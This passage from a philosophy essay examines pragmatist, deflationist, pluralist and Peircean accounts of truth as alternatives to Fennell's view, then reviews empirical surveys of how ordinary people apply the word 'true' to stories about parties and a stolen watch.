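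Frápolli supports this with an account of sentences containing "true". Like Ramsey, she thinks they let us generalise. To say "She told the truth" is to say that, for some statement p, she said that p, and p. Scientists who seek the truth about the structure of DNA want to say that DNA is a double helix if it is one, and that it is not if it is not. Wanting this does not require them to be certain of the answer or commit them to a correspondence theory.

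Relativism does not even protect well against dogmatism. Someone who defines truth by her community's present standards can tolerate other communities, since she thinks they have their own truths. But she cannot admit that her own community's justified beliefs might be false, because her definition makes them true.

Frápolli also notes that "truth" can refer to the complete collection of true claims. She thinks this sense allowed Peirce to look for truth at the end of inquiry and James to look for it in the long run. Inquirers might complete that collection only then, if ever, but they can understand what "true" means without completing it. Her method is pragmatist, because she begins with what speakers do with the word, but she does not propose a pragmatist theory of truth. If she is right, a pragmatist can avoid both relativism and dogmatism without the long-run account.

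### Should pragmatists become deflationists?

Stump (2025), in *Lessons from Pragmatism for Philosophers of Science*, similarly argues that pragmatists should leave truth undefined and adopt deflationism. Peirce, James and Dewey agreed about fallibilism and the practical nature of inquiry but not about truth, and critics attacked their remarks about truth more than anything else. Stump suggests that pragmatists can still describe how people use the word "true" in particular contexts, as long as they do not present the description as a definition. In a note, he observes that Fennell tries to rescue a pragmatist account of truth without mentioning deflationism.

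Deflationism separates truth from justification without leading to relativism or radical scepticism, which is most of what Fennell wants. It does not itself explain why good evidence is a guide to truth, but a deflationist can explain this case by case. For example, a ship disappears hull first because the earth's surface curves, so watching ships is a way to find out about the earth's shape. Fennell has no better explanation, because he has to rely on induction.

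Stump's own version is less convincing than deflationism. He criticises Misak for saying that when we call a belief true, we bet that it will keep standing up to evidence. He thinks this prediction adds nothing to the evidence we already have, and that anyone who makes it seems to deny that the belief is fallible. But people can make a prediction while admitting that it may fail, and Misak explicitly says that we might be mistaken. A doctor who thinks that smoking causes lung cancer will naturally expect future studies to agree, because she expects the effects of smoking to influence their results.

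Stump says that if someone asks whether it is really true that smoking causes lung cancer, we should say yes, point to the many good studies, and stop there. He also writes, "We say that it is true because we have very good evidence." This correctly explains why we are entitled to say it. But smoking caused lung cancer before anyone had studied it, so the claim was already true. Stump wants pragmatists to reject a "static" conception of truth, on which a claim is true or false whatever the state of inquiry, but a deflationist has no reason to reject it. The schema implies that the truth about smoking changes only if the effects of smoking do.

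### Pluralism about truth

Pluralists think that truth may be different things in different subjects. "Water is H2O" might be true because it corresponds to reality, and "11 is a prime number" because it fits with the axioms of arithmetic. Kaspers (2022), in *Alethic pluralism for pragmatists*, argues that pragmatists should accept correspondence in science and keep a pragmatist notion of truth for other subjects, such as matters of taste. His argument for correspondence in science runs roughly as follows:

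1. Two incompatible theories might both pass every practical test, however far inquiry went.
2. A pragmatist who recognises no truth beyond such tests has to say that neither theory is false, so the scientists who disagree about them are not at fault.
3. A confident scientist thinks that her own theory would probably pass every test. She can then expect a rival theory to be either worse than hers or just as good, and in either case she has no reason to change her mind.
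4. So the pragmatist view gives overconfident scientists an excuse to be stubborn.
5. On the correspondence theory, at least one of two incompatible theories is false even if both pass every test, so a scientist has more reason to take her rivals seriously.
6. It is therefore useful for scientists to believe that truth is correspondence, and a pragmatist cannot consistently call this belief useful but incorrect.

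Step 5 exaggerates the difference. A scientist who is very confident that her theory corresponds to reality will also conclude that her rival's theory is false, and she can be just as stubborn about it. Scientists are usually stubborn because they overrate their evidence, which they can do on any theory of truth. Step 6 is doubtful too. Fennell's account does not equate truth with present usefulness, so he could say that the belief in correspondence is useful now but would not pass the tests in the long run.

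Kaspers's two theories nevertheless raise the same problem for Fennell as two communities that settle permanently on opposite answers. Pluralists avoid this problem in science by accepting correspondence there, but then pragmatist truth contributes very little to the argument about relativism. The shape of the earth is a scientific matter, so the pluralist gives the same account of it as the realist and, like the realist, has to explain why evidence is a guide to it.

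### Combining correspondence with inquiry

Lane (2020), in *Truth as Representation, Not Will*, reads Peirce as holding both that a true belief represents reality and that enough investigation would permanently settle it. The first aspect gives the verbal definition of "true", and the second connects the concept to what inquirers do. Peirce's idea of reality likewise has a realist side and a side closer to idealism, which Lane reads as compatible. Peirce took reality to be independent of what anyone actually thinks but not of what inquiry would settle on.

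Lane also says that facts help to explain why inquiry settles where it does. For example, astronomers come to agree that the earth is round because it is round. This makes the account attractive, but the explanation threatens to be circular if "It is a fact that the earth is round" means only that inquiry would settle on that belief, because the fact would then be the same thing it was supposed to explain. Lane can avoid this by giving the realist aspect priority. The earth's shape then explains why astronomers agree, and we can learn the shape from their agreement.

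Lost facts raise a similar problem for the account. If no investigation would ever settle how often Churchill sneezed in 1945, a statement of the right number represents reality, but inquiry would never settle on it. Lane reports that Peirce tried at least three solutions to this problem, and thinks that none is clearly adequate. Someone who insists on both aspects must say that the statement is not true. Calling it true means treating the realist aspect as sufficient for truth, which is a correspondence theory with a pragmatist account of inquiry.

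A related proposal is that truth works as a fallibilist reserve, meaning that we never equate truth with present justification, so we can always say that a justified belief may be untrue. On this view, "true" has a realist sense, but we can understand its purpose only by looking at how people revise their beliefs. This is the cautionary use that Rorty described, without his appeal to a better audience. The proposal fits fallibilism better than accounts that rely on ideal knowledge do. It explains the use of "true" without defining truth by justification, so a fallibilist realist could accept it, as could the later Putnam, who was a natural realist.

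### How people use "true"

Fennell's argument starts from the intuitions that truth does not depend on justification and that better justification makes truth more likely. If hardly anyone shared these intuitions, there would be less reason to want a theory that respects both. Philosophers usually consult their own intuitions about truth, but some have asked other people about theirs.

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss interviewed about 300 people in the 1930s. Reuter and Brun (2021) report in *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth* that he asked questions such as what all true things have in common, and that the answers varied widely. That may show only that people find concepts hard to define, just as most of us can recognize a game without being able to define "game".

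In 2013 Robert Barnard and Joseph Ulatowski recruited hundreds of people online and randomly assigned them to read one of two descriptions. In one, Anna does a simple calculation and discovers that 30 + 55 = 85. In the other, Bruno paints his house the colour of a clear summer sky and claims that it is blue. Everyone rated the statement "If a claim reports how the world is, then it is true" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.63 for those who read about Bruno and 2.81 for those who read about Anna. People may therefore connect truth with correspondence more readily for houses than for numbers. But the lower rating may also reflect doubt that arithmetic reports how the world is, which is a doubt about arithmetic rather than truth.

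Reuter and Brun gave people stories about empirical matters and asked them directly whether particular answers were true. In one story, Jill told Robert that she would go to a party, so he tells a friend that she is there, but she has changed her plans and is not. In another, Maria bought a certain Rolex and put it in her safe, so she says that it is there, but a burglar has taken it. Both speakers have good evidence and are wrong, like the ancients who believed that the earth was flat. In other versions, the speakers are right by luck. Robert has forgotten that Jill told him she would not go, and says that she is at the party. Maria has forgotten that she bought the watch, and says that she does not have it.

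| Version of the story | Called Robert's answer true | Called Maria's answer true |
|---|---|---|
| Good evidence, but wrong (91 people) | 59.6% | 56.8% |
| Forgotten evidence, but right (94 people) | 65.2% | 35.4% |

If everyone judged truth by the facts, nobody would have called the answers in the first row true, and everybody would have called those in the second row true. If everyone judged by how well an answer fits the speaker's other beliefs, the results would have been reversed. Reuter and Brun conclude that "true" may be ambiguous between correspondence and coherence even when applied to watches and parties. They repeated the first version with 100 other people, this time stating the claim in the question, for example "Was Robert's answer that Jill is at the party, true or false?" For Robert, 23 people said "true", 24 said "false" and 3 were not sure. For Maria, the figures were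 32, 16 and 2.

Participants might have been answering an easier question, such as whether Maria was honest. To test this, the researchers gave the story of the stolen watch to 137 more people in three groups. They asked the first group only whether Maria's answer was true or false, and 71.1% said "true". They first asked the second group whether she had answered to the best of her knowledge, which let people say that she was honest. Everyone said that she had, and 51.1% then called her answer true. In the third group, 44.7% called her answer "correct". Some people in the first group therefore probably meant that Maria was honest, although the difference between 71.1% and 51.1% was only marginally significant. But honesty does not easily explain why about half of the second group still called her answer true after saying that she had done her best.

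Reason's *The Surprising Divide Over What Counts as True* (2026) describes a later survey that produced a similar split. Researchers asked 128 people about a woman who sincerely but wrongly said that a man called Tom was at a party. They had to choose between "true" and "false", and 68 (53%) chose one answer and the rest chose the other. People's general conception of truth modestly predicted their choice.

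These results show that philosophers should not assume that everyone uses "true" as they do. Ulatowski goes further and argues that the commonsense view of truth is fragmented across subjects of conversation and groups of people. There is less evidence about other languages. Reuter and Brun included only native English speakers, and Wyatt and Ulatowski, in *Looking across languages*, point out that analytic philosophers also tend to rely on intuitions they express in English.

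The results are weaker evidence against the first intuition. Everyone who read about Maria knew that the watch was gone, including those who called her answer true. Reuter and Brun did not ask them whether it was true that the watch was in the safe, because they expected readers to answer from their own knowledge. So these readers could still distinguish between what Maria had good reason to believe and what was in the safe, even if they did not use "true" to mark the difference. The first intuition requires that distinction, and a deflationist can state it without the word "true".

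None of these stories tests the second intuition. To test it, researchers could describe two people who disagree about what is in a safe, one who looked inside this morning and one who looked last year, and ask which is more likely to be right. Most people would probably choose the one who looked this morning. But they could give that answer whether they thought of truth as correspondence, as what lasts in the long run or as nothing much, so it would not favour Fennell's account over its rivals.
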